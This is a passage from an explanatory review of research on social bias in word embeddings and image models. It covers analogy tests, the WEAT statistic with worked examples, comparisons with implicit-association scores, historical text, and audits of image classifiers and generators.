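"Homemaker" was therefore the best candidate left after the program had ruled out a better one. But letting the program return words from the question also spoils harmless analogies. On a standard set of questions, accuracy fell from 74% to 21%, often because the program returned answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". The step from "man" to "woman" is short compared with the distance between most words, so the word nearest the result is usually the starting word. An answer of "computer programmer" therefore doesn't prove that the embedding lacks a stereotype, just as an answer of "king" doesn't prove that it lacks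 the difference between kings and queens.

The researcher's expectations have less influence on the program that generated pairs for "she" and "he", because nobody has to choose "doctor" in advance, but its results still depend on technical settings. Bolukbasi and colleagues used only words from the 50,000 most common, which excluded "gynecologist", the 51,839th. When Nissim and colleagues applied the same scoring formula to "man is to doctor as woman is to", the answer was "nurse" with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. A stricter limit on how far apart the paired words could be gave "doctors". It is unclear whether "gynecologist" reflects a belief about doctors or the fact that gynaecologists treat women.

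Selective reporting makes the problem worse. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini's team had accidentally run the search backwards and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". The team had looked for biased examples in a list of top results, which can contain support for either conclusion. They corrected the mistake in later versions of the paper.

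Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases, but they conclude that analogies are probably the wrong tool for measuring bias. Their objection does not affect the ranking of occupations, which does not involve searching for a missing word.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) avoids the search by fixing all the words in advance. The researcher picks two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as words about careers and families. The association of one target word w is its average cosine similarity with A minus its average cosine similarity with B:

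s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic adds up these associations for X and subtracts the total for Y:

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

To find out whether chance could explain the result, the researcher pools the target words and divides them into two equal sets in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these splits whose S is at least as large as the real one:

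p = share of splits (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) with S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) ≥ S(X, Y, A, B)

The effect size takes its usual form:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A small example shows how these measures can disagree. In a hypothetical embedding with two dimensions, each word is an arrow at some angle. "Career" is at 0 degrees, "John" at 20, "Paul" at 40, "Amy" at 50, "Lisa" at 70 and "family" at 90.

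| Name | Angle | Cosine with "career" | Cosine with "family" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 20° | 0.940 | 0.342 | 0.598 |
| Paul | 40° | 0.766 | 0.643 | 0.123 |
| Amy | 50° | 0.643 | 0.766 | −0.123 |
| Lisa | 70° | 0.342 | 0.940 | −0.598 |

The men's names average 0.36 and the women's −0.36, a difference of 0.72. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.43, so

d = 0.721 / 0.432 = 1.67

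This is a large effect. (The calculation uses the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. Dividing by one less, as statisticians do for samples, would give 1.45.)

The test statistic S is 0.721 − (−0.721) = 1.44. There are only six ways to choose which two names go in the first set:

| First set | S |
|---|---|
| John, Paul | 1.44 |
| John, Amy | 0.95 |
| John, Lisa | 0 |
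| Paul, Amy | 0 |
| Paul, Lisa | −0.95 |
| Amy, Lisa | −1.44 |

Only the real grouping reaches 1.44, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, which is impossible with two names in each set, however strong the association. Three names in each set allow 20 splits, so the lowest possible p-value is exactly 0.05. A significant result requires at least four names in each set, which allow 70 splits. Eight in each set allow 12,870.

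The formula in the paper that introduced WEAT counts only splits with an S strictly greater than the real one, which would make p zero in this example. The paper's text refers to a difference as large as the observed one "or greater", which makes p 1/6.

### What the test found in web text

Caliskan and colleagues used a GloVe embedding that its makers had already trained on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages containing about 840 billion words, so they could not adjust the training to get the result they wanted. They also took their word lists from earlier psychology studies. For example, the career words included "salary" and "office", and the family words included "wedding" and "cousins".

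They then repeated the tests on the word2vec embedding of news articles that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, which Google had trained on about 100 billion words. The final version of the paper gives these effect sizes:

| Target words | Attribute words | d, web text | p, web text | d, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| White and Black names from the first race IAT | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 |
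| White and Black names from the 2004 résumé experiment | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.24 |
| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
| Maths and arts | Male and female words | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts | Male and female words | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.24 |
| Young and old people's names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 1.21 | 10⁻² | −0.08 |

A positive number means the words listed first go together. In web text, male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, and science was closer to male words than the arts were. All ten of the paper's tests on web text were statistically significant and matched the direction of the human results.

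The news embedding reproduced the gender results almost exactly, but the association between white names and pleasant words was less than half as strong for the names from the first race IAT. The association for young people's names disappeared. An early draft by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reported significant results in every news test, which the final version corrects. Caliskan and colleagues note that many of the names are rare in the smaller news collection, which makes their vectors less reliable. News articles may also discuss people differently from the rest of the web. These explanations can't be separated by comparing the two embeddings, because both the text and the program changed.

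Some Black names from the first race IAT were also too rare in web text to use, so the researchers dropped them and removed the same number of white names at random. The test therefore covers 32 names from each group and leaves out the Black names that people write about least.

### Why WEAT and IAT effect sizes are not comparable

The association of male names with career words and female names with family words had an effect size of 1.81 in web text and 0.72 in an online IAT with about 39,000 participants. The ratio of these figures doesn't show how much more biased web text is than people, because the IAT figure depends on how much people differ from one another and the WEAT figure on how much words differ. Caliskan and colleagues compare their method to measuring the average association of everyone who wrote the text, without being able to see how the writers vary. If half the writers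 held a strong stereotype and half held none, the embedding could look the same as if everyone held a mild one.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues note in a footnote to their draft that WEAT's effect size also has a maximum of 2. This limit applies when the two sets of target words are the same size. If every male name scored 1 and every female name scored −1, the averages would differ by 2 and the standard deviation would be 1, giving an effect size of 2. An effect size of 1.81 is close to that maximum, so the scores for the two sets of names barely overlap.

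Two groups of names can have a large d even when they are close together. Suppose the four names in the toy example moved to 42.5, 44.5, 45.5 and 47.5 degrees, each a tenth as far from the midpoint between "career" and "family" as before. The difference between the averages would fall from 0.72 to 0.07, but the standard deviation would shrink by almost the same proportion, so d would still be 1.66.

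A low p-value also means different things in the two tests. In an IAT study, it suggests that other people from the same population would show a similar average. In WEAT, it suggests that randomly dividing these words would rarely produce so large a gap. A low WEAT p-value is little evidence of whether another collection of text would give the same result, as the names of young and old people illustrate.

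### One mechanism for facts and prejudices

To compare occupations with employment figures, Caliskan and colleagues used a version of the WEAT formula that works for one target word at a time:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in A and B

The researchers found a correlation of 0.90 between an occupation's association with female words and women's share of its workers. A straight line through the data therefore accounts for 81% of the variation in those shares. The comparison is partly approximate because the embedding has no vectors for job titles of several words, so the researchers had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer". They also compared the associations of 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jordan, with the 1990 census and found a correlation of 0.84.

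A high correlation shows that the embedding puts occupations in roughly the right order, but not that the differences between them are the right size. If web text exaggerated every gap between male and female occupations by the same factor, the correlation would still be 0.90. The researchers could predict the share of women in an occupation only after fitting a line to the official figures.

Training doesn't distinguish facts from prejudices, so text with "nurse" near "she" and text with a Black man's name near "prison" both shift the vectors slightly. Employment statistics can show whether the association between nursing and women is accurate. No statistics exist for how pleasant a person's name ought to be, so the embedding's association between white names and pleasant words can't be checked this way.

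Caliskan and colleagues suggest that if a simple program can pick up these associations from text alone, children might pick them up partly by learning to speak and read. They propose that anyone with a more complicated theory of how prejudice spreads should first rule this out. Their results make the idea plausible by showing that ordinary writing contains the associations, but they do not show that people learn them from it. Writers who already held the same attitudes for other reasons would have produced the same text.

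## Do embedding scores predict what people or systems do?

A WEAT score describes a collection of text. Social scientists have used such scores to study the people who speak a language, and engineers have used them to judge whether software built on an embedding will treat some groups worse than others. The score alone cannot justify either use, so researchers have compared embeddings with people's test results and with the behaviour of finished software.

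### Languages and their speakers

If people pick up stereotypes from language, speakers of a language with stronger gender associations should have stronger associations themselves. In *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) tested this with the scores of 657,335 people in 39 countries who had taken an IAT about gender, careers and family on the Project Implicit website. The average D score was 0.38, so participants tended to associate men with careers and women with family. Women scored slightly higher than men (0.41 against 0.32).

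The researchers adjusted the IAT scores for age, sex and the order of the two pairings, then averaged them by country. For each of the countries' 25 main languages, they calculated a WEAT-style effect size from embeddings of Wikipedia and of film and television subtitles. Speakers of languages with stronger associations in their text had higher IAT scores. The correlation was 0.48 for Wikipedia and 0.50 for subtitles, which covered only 20 of the languages. Neither set of effect sizes correlated reliably with the stereotypes participants stated when asked.

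Hundreds of thousands of people took the test, but the correlation for Wikipedia is based on 25 data points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.74, so the true relationship could be weak or strong. The points also aren't fully independent, since Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related and their speakers live in similar societies. Participants took the test in English, and the researchers had to assume that most of them grew up speaking their country's main language. The researchers argue that testing in English made a link with the local language harder to find.

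Comparing British and American English avoids some of these problems. Lewis and Lupyan registered their prediction in advance and used IATs on 31 topics, such as "lawyers and politicians". American participants tended to score higher than British participants on topics where the association was stronger in American text than in British text, but the correlation was only about 0.3.

### Which topics do people like?

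Other researchers have compared many topics within one population. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, used about 200,000 completed IATs on 95 pairs of concepts, including dogs and cats, astrology and science, and gay and straight people. They averaged the scores for each pair and tried to predict those averages from a word2vec embedding trained on news articles.

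The WEAT formula accounted for 13% of the variation between topics, and a different method accounted for 26%. For the second method, the researchers took 13,915 words that people had rated for pleasantness and trained a statistical model to estimate each rating from the word's vector. They then used it to estimate the pleasantness of the concepts in the IATs. This method learns from far more words than WEAT, which depends on a short list of pleasant and unpleasant words.

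The model's estimates matched questionnaires less well. They explained no more than 13% of the variation in any of 11 questionnaire measures, and they best matched what participants thought their culture felt about a topic, not what participants said they felt themselves. Stated preferences alone explained 24% of the variation in IAT averages, and adding the estimates from text raised this to 41%. Bhatia and Walasek conclude that language reflects implicit attitudes in particular. Their result supports the view that average IAT scores contain something questionnaires do not measure, but it does not show whether one person's score reveals a hidden attitude.

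The model predicted that people would prefer Pepsi to Coke and old people to young people, but the IAT averages showed the opposite. The researchers suspect that the Coke prediction failed because "coke" is also the name of a drug and a fuel. The model explained 55% of the variation for IATs that used words but only 12% for those that used pictures, where the researchers had to choose a phrase to stand for the images. When they added words suggested by participants, the overall figure rose from 26% to 32%, so poor phrases caused part of the problem.

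Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024), in *Echoes of Culture*, compared about 100,000 English-speaking Americans' attitudes toward 55 topics with embeddings of current English, 200 years of English books and 53 other languages. The embeddings of current English correlated strongly with implicit attitudes but not with explicit ones. The correlation with implicit attitudes persisted across the two centuries of books and in most of the other languages. Few of these Americans have probably read much from the 1820s or anything in most of the 53 languages, so they can't have learned their attitudes directly from those texts. People in many times and places may share some preferences, such as being rich over being poor, or pass them down by other means.

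### A century of stereotypes in print

Embeddings of old books and newspapers can be used to study attitudes from before anyone ran surveys. In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues used a separate embedding for each decade of American text from 1910 to 1990. They measured whether words for occupations were closer to words for women or for men, then compared the results with census figures. On average, occupations were closer to words for men, but the gap narrowed from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of those jobs grew.

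The share of women in an occupation explains only part of its association with women's words. When crowd workers rated an occupation as more feminine than that share would suggest, its name also tended to be closer to women's words in the embedding than the share would predict. The correlation between these two differences was 0.81.

The adjectives associated with women and with Asian surnames also changed. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top 100 by 1990. Words about competence, such as "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. Garg and colleagues checked some of these results against surveys in which Princeton students picked adjectives to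 describe Chinese people. Changes in the students' answers between 1933 and 1969 explained 47% of the variation in how the embeddings changed, but the comparison covers at most 15 adjectives.

In a 2022 study of English-language books from the past two centuries, Tessa Charlesworth, Aylin Caliskan and Mahzarin Banaji measured the content of stereotypes separately from their tone. The traits most associated with a social group often changed from decade to decade, but their average tone, positive or negative, stayed much the same. Someone who tracked only individual insults could therefore mistake a change in vocabulary for a change in attitude.

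Historical embeddings leave out a lot. Garg and colleagues could not apply their method to Black Americans, because Black and white Americans share many surnames. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* began with a list of 93 stigmatised identities, but the researchers had to merge several of them. A single word such as "bipolar" does not distinguish people with symptoms from people in remission. Writers published in 1910 also may not have thought as most people did.

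### Why correlation leaves the direction open

Text could shape people's associations, people could write their existing associations into text, or social conditions could produce both. In a country where few women have paid jobs, writers will mention women mostly in connection with the home, and residents will see few women in offices. IAT scores and embeddings would then match even if nobody learned the association from reading.

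Lewis and Lupyan looked for a feature of language that does not depend on what writers think. Some languages have separate words for men and women in many occupations, like "waiter" and "waitress" in English. Spanish writers have to use a masculine or feminine word for "nurse", and Finnish writers use a neutral one, whatever they think about men becoming nurses. Speakers of languages with more of these paired job titles had higher IAT scores, with a correlation of 0.57. This fits the idea that language influences people, because such vocabulary changes slowly and for reasons that have little to do with opinions about who should be a nurse.

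Other results in the same study fit that idea less well. Speakers of the 12 languages with grammatical gender had similar IAT scores to speakers of the 13 without it. Countries with older populations had higher scores even after adjustment for each participant's age, so some difference between societies may affect both language and attitudes. Lupyan said in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that the persistence of the correlation under various controls "does suggest a causal influence", but the paper says that its approach cannot fully separate the possible explanations.

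Some words that have nothing to do with social groups usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant words, although people do not consciously rate them as better or worse than other words. In two experiments in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*, seeing such a word helped people judge other words or pictures that were pleasant or unpleasant in the same way as the words it usually appears near. It is hard to see what besides language would produce these reactions, but the researchers say only that language "may have fostered" them. A faint reaction to an ordinary word is also very different from a racial attitude.

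*Are You What You Read?* found a link between the language newspapers use about immigration and their readers' implicit attitudes. Readers who already dislike immigration may choose the *Daily Mail* over the *Guardian*, and reading it may then strengthen their dislike. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to vary what people read, or track the newspapers' language and readers' attitudes over time to see which changes first.

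### How rare names can look unpleasant

A correlation can also arise because WEAT measures something other than attitudes. For *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) collected 1.12 billion tweets posted from 214 American metropolitan areas between 2010 and 2014. Most areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding from scratch, so the researchers trained one word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn equally from all the areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

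They then ran a WEAT on each local embedding, with the white and Black names and the pleasant and unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues had used. A higher score meant that white names were closer to pleasant words. They compared the scores with five other measures of each area: average race IAT scores, how much more warmly IAT participants said they felt towards white people than towards Black people, white survey respondents' racial resentment, their opposition to affirmative action, and residential segregation.

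The table shows the strength of each relationship. The first row gives ordinary correlations, and each later row gives estimates on the same scale, adjusted for other differences between the areas. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. The "standard controls" are poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region.

| Allowing for | IAT scores | Warmth | Resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Segregation |
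|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Without controls, WEAT scores predicted all five measures, but three of the relationships were the reverse of what would be expected. Areas whose tweets seemed more biased had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregation. All five relationships persisted under the standard controls, but none remained significant once the researchers controlled for a single variable, the share of names in an area's tweets that were Black.

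People use positive words more often than negative ones. Embeddings also tend to place words near others of similar frequency, regardless of meaning. A rare name can therefore end up near unpleasant words merely because both are rare.

Suppose a toy embedding has two numbers per word, and the second reflects how common the word is. Pleasant words are at (4, 3) and unpleasant words at (4, −3). A fairly common name at (5, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with both, so it counts as neutral. A rare name at (4, −3) has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with pleasant words and 1 with unpleasant ones. WEAT would show a strong bias against the rare name even if nobody had written anything unkind about people with that name.

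Black names are rarer in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so WEAT scores are higher there. Those areas also differ from others in racial attitudes and segregation, which is enough to produce the correlations. The opposite signs may partly reflect differences in who took part. The IAT and warmth averages include Black participants, who would probably lower them in areas with a large Black population, while the two survey measures cover only white respondents.

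Van Loon and colleagues call the original correlations spurious. Their case is strongest for the IAT, where the correlation weakened from 0.23 to 0.06. For segregation it weakened only from −0.19 to −0.12, the same value that had been significant with the standard controls, so a weak relationship may remain. The study also does not show that frequency explains the racial associations found by Caliskan and colleagues, who used a different program and far more text. But it makes those associations harder to interpret, because the names in that earlier work also differed in frequency.

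Word frequency could also distort historical comparisons. If Asian surnames became more common in American books as the Asian population grew, they could have moved away from words such as "barbaric" partly for that reason. Van Loon and colleagues recommend that researchers control for how often each group's words appear, or use embeddings designed to ignore frequency.

### Does a biased embedding make biased software?

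Engineers once built many language programs on word embeddings, and many hoped that removing bias from the embedding would make the program fairer. When Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), they knew of no earlier research that had tested this. They counted 34 papers published since the start of 2020 that used WEAT or a version of it for whole sentences.

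The researchers tested two kinds of software. The first works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" refers to the physician, and so would "she". A biased program does worse on the version with "she". The second detects hate speech, and it is biased if it works better for tweets aimed at one group than at another. The researchers measured gaps in precision (the share of flagged tweets that really are hate speech) and recall (the share of hate speech that the program flags), and used the corresponding measures for pronouns.

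The researchers made embeddings with different amounts of bias to test whether bias in an embedding and bias in the software trained on it rise and fall together. They made some by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text, and others by pushing the vectors of chosen words together or apart. They then trained the software on each embedding and compared the software's performance gaps with the embedding's WEAT scores. They used word2vec and fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling, and tested hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

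No correlation held across the experiments. The clearest, a moderate positive one for pronouns with word2vec, did not appear with fastText. For English hate speech, recall gaps rose with WEAT scores when the researchers altered the vectors but fell when they altered the training text. Even before any alteration, the choice between fastText and word2vec could reverse the bias. With fastText, the detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

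Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the tests compared in the earlier study measured different stereotypes. One of that study's WEATs measured whether maths was closer to male words than the arts were, while the pronoun test was about occupations such as physician and secretary. An embedding could easily be biased about one and not the other. Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the embeddings and took the WEAT words from the data used to test the software.

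For pronouns, the correlations were between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original WEAT lists and rose to between 0.83 and 0.91 with matched words. For hate speech, matching the words made little difference, and the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 for gender and race. Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun task resembles WEAT because the program has to link a word such as "she" to a word such as "physician". Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole sentence, and a harmless sentence can contain a hateful word.

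The high correlations come from favourable conditions. The researchers altered the embeddings using expanded versions of the same word lists, so they changed the associations that both tests measure. Their results show that moving "physician" towards "he" affects both WEAT and the pronoun program, but not that WEAT could pick the fairer of two embeddings that different companies had trained on different text.

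A low WEAT score does not guarantee that a system is unbiased either. When the matched WEAT score was zero, the pronoun program still scored about 10 points higher, on a measure that combines precision and recall, for stereotypical sentences. The program also learns from its own training examples, which may contain the same stereotype. Some methods for removing bias make a low score less reliable. They lower the score but leave stereotypically female words clustered together, as Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019, and the program can still use those clusters.

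Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that WEAT remains useful for describing bias in human writing but that engineers should not use it to measure progress toward fairer software. The 2024 results soften this advice only slightly. A high score on words that match the task is a good reason to investigate a pronoun program, but a score of zero does not show that the program is unbiased. For hate speech detection, neither high nor low scores are much help. An engineer who matches the words as Katô and Miyao did also needs test data for the finished program, and can use that data to measure the program's errors directly.

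## What do image models learn about groups of people?

Like word embeddings, image models pick up associations from what appears together in their training data. Pictures are harder to keep neutral than text, because a writer can mention a doctor without giving the doctor's sex, but a picture of a doctor has to show a particular person.

### Associations from unlabelled pictures

Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested two models from 2020 that learn without labels or captions. OpenAI's iGPT treats a picture as a long row of pixels and learns to predict each pixel from the ones before it. If most men in its training photographs wear jackets, a man's face makes a jacket more likely further down the picture, so the numbers the model uses to represent the face come to include information about jackets. Google's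 SimCLRv2 makes two altered versions of each photograph by cropping, recolouring and blurring it, and learns to give both a similar embedding. If one crop shows a woman's face and the other shows the kitchen behind her, training makes the embeddings of women and kitchens more similar.

Both models learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. To measure the models' associations, Steed and Caliskan created the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), which applies the WEAT formula to embeddings of pictures. They reused pictures from existing IATs where they could. For tests that used words, they searched for pictures to represent them, such as a sunset for "pleasant" and a morgue for "unpleasant".

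They tried to reproduce 15 associations known from tests on people, and at least one model showed eight of them. The table gives the effect sizes, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05:

| Association | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 0.34 | 1.69* |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 1.67* | −0.30 |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 1.26* | −0.19 |
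| Other people pleasant, Arab Muslims unpleasant | 0.86* | 1.06* |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.62* | 0.74* |
| Men with science, women with the arts | 0.44* | −0.10 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38* |
| The same, with more modern objects | 0.88 | 1.28* |

Only two of these associations were significant in both models, and the last two rows are versions of the same test, so "eight out of 15" makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

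The seven associations that neither model reproduced concerned age, race, religion, sexuality, disability, Asian Americans and Native Americans. Steed and Caliskan think this is probably because these tests had fewer than ten pictures of each group. Their results on race support this. With six pictures per group, both models slightly associated Black people with pleasantness, though not significantly. With 40 pictures per group, iGPT associated white people with pleasantness (effect size 1.16). But the skin-tone and weapon tests gave significant results with only six or seven pictures per group, so sample size can't be the only factor. The choice of pictures also matters, since iGPT's association between men and science disappeared in a set of pictures with equal numbers of Black and white people.

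The researchers also gave iGPT ten artificial portraits, cropped below the neck, and had it complete each one eight times. In the completed pictures of women, 52.5% showed a bikini or low-cut top. In those of men, 42.5% showed suits or other work clothes, and 7.5% showed the men shirtless or in low-cut tops. Ten faces are too few for a precise estimate, but the experiment shows how an association in a model can affect the pictures it generates.

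### When a model exaggerates its training data

A model can also be more skewed than the pictures it learned from, which researchers call bias amplification. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied a program that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Men made up 33% of the people cooking in its training pictures but only 16% of the people it labelled as cooking in new pictures. For "serving", the share of men fell from 40% to 12%.

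For example, suppose a program labels the cook's sex in 100 new pictures, 67 of women and 33 of men, and the sex is clear in half the pictures of each. The program labels the clear pictures correctly. It labels the rest "woman", which is the best guess for each one because most cooks in its training pictures were women. It therefore finds only 16 or 17 of the men and labels the others as women.

Across all activities, the skew grew by an average of 5 percentage points, and by about 7 points for activities that were already heavily skewed. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Zhao and colleagues reduced it by adjusting the program's answers for a whole batch of pictures at once, so that the ratio of men to women in each activity stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This cut the average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the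 share of men rose from 16% to 20%. The method treats the training data as the standard, so even a perfect correction would have raised that share only to the 33% in the training data.

How much a model amplifies bias depends on how engineers build and train it. In experiments with image classifiers, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found that amplification first grew as the researchers reduced the number of training pictures, then shrank when very few were left.

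### Errors caused by missing faces

Some image software fails for one group because its makers used too few pictures of that group. The best-known evidence is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photo of their face. The audit, which *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) reviews, found that the programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women more than 30% of the time. The causes were unbalanced training data and tests that did not report results for each group separately.

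Training a face program on more pictures of dark-skinned women can help it, but the cooking program would not improve with more pictures that have the same skew. The companies in the audit updated their software, and a follow-up in 2019 found much smaller gaps, especially for darker-skinned women.

Other face software still had large gaps between groups that year. The US standards agency NIST tested programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person. The programs wrongly matched two different people many times more often for some groups than for others. A false match can let a stranger unlock someone's phone or make an innocent person a suspect.

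### What online pictures show and how they affect viewers

Image models learn largely from the web, so they can pick up the skew of online pictures. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google Images results for each of 3,495 occupations and social roles, such as "neighbour". They hired 6,392 people to label the faces by sex. To compare the pictures with a word2vec embedding of news articles, they placed every category on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

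Pictures and text tended to lean towards the same gender, with a correlation of 0.5, but pictures leaned further, whether towards men or women. On average, pictures also leaned more towards men (0.14, against 0.03 for text). These two averages are not fully comparable, because the picture score is a share of faces and the text score is a distance between vectors that the researchers rescaled. The comparison with employment statistics is more reliable. Across 685 occupations, the average share of men was about 54% in official figures and 57.5% in Google Images. This average exaggeration is modest, but it can be much larger for a single occupation.

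The researchers ran an experiment with 423 Americans to test whether such pictures affect people. Some searched Google Images for occupations, some searched Google News for written descriptions of them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with men or women. On a scale from 0 to 1, associations were 0.06 stronger among people who had searched for pictures than in either of the other groups, and searching for text had no measurable effect.

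Participants also took an IAT on gender and science. The picture group's average D score was 0.11 higher than the control group's, and a difference remained three days later. The picture group's score was not significantly higher than the text group's. Guilbeault and colleagues call the IAT result only suggestive because the test's reliability is debated.

Online media also give a skewed impression of age. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos and found that women consistently appeared younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. The gap also appears in collections that record celebrities' real ages, so make-up and viewers' guesses cannot fully explain it. In pictures from the film database IMDb, for example,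 women were 6.5 years younger on average, though this may partly reflect whom the film industry hires.

In a second experiment with 459 participants, those who found and uploaded a picture of a woman for an occupation guessed an age for its workers that was 1.75 years lower than the control group's guess. Those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed an age 0.64 years higher than the control group's. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so their earlier beliefs may explain part of the difference.

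The same pattern appeared in text from a language model. In June 2024 the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed, write 34,560 résumés for people with male or female names. The women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience in the same occupations. When the model graded the résumés, it gave older applicants higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men.

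### Image generators and attempts to diversify them

A text-to-image generator learns from captioned pictures and produces new pictures from a written request, or prompt. If a prompt asks only for "a surgeon", the generator still has to produce a person with a particular sex, age and skin colour. Companies can use these pictures in adverts, where the people shown may affect which users see the advert.

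In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion exaggerated existing gender and racial gaps when given prompts for occupations and character traits. Explicitly asking for people who did not fit the stereotype had only a limited effect. The same year, Sasha Luccioni and colleagues tested image generators on about 150 occupations and found that white people and men dominated the pictures.

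One response is to add words to the prompt that ask for a wider range of people. Balestrio describes an early test in which such additions made the pictures somewhat more diverse, but the effect depended heavily on the exact wording. Applying one instruction to every request can also produce absurd results. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it had shown German soldiers of the Nazi era as Black and Asian. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense.

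### Equal numbers or real numbers?

Auditors usually compare generated pictures either with an equal split of men and women or with labour statistics. The same pictures can under-represent women by one standard and over-represent them by the other. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. In three of the versions, women made up between 12% and 20% of the generated pilots, which is far below half but above their actual 9% share of American pilots.

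For most of the other occupations, the pictures failed both tests. Women averaged about 50% of the workforce across the 20 occupations but only 24% of the people in the 8,000 pictures. Nearly half of American scientists are women, yet women made up at most 18% of the scientists in any version's pictures. Newer versions did not improve steadily. The share of men was 77% in the two oldest versions, rose to 81% in the next, SDXL, and fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. All four are now old models, so these figures are weak evidence about today's best commercial generators.

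Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested 13 commercial generators in the summer of 2025 with 75 prompts about people at work. Contreras works for Aymara, the company that makes the testing tool. The labour figures in the table are averages for the United States, which Contreras collected with the help of language models:

| Type of profession | Men in pictures | Men in the workforce |
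|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 93.0% | 81.1% |
| Not stereotyped | 68.3% | 49.8% |
| Stereotypically female | 22.5% | 17.0% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes about occupations. The table supports this for male-dominated professions, but in female-dominated ones the pictures contained slightly more men than the workforce does. A general tendency to show too many men, combined with ordinary stereotypes, fits all three rows better.

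The overall share of men also varied widely between generators, from 47% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73% for Recraft V3, with Google's Imagen 4 close to parity at 52%. A balanced total doesn't prove that a generator is free of stereotypes, because one that drew every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman could also produce 50% men overall.

### Small changes in wording

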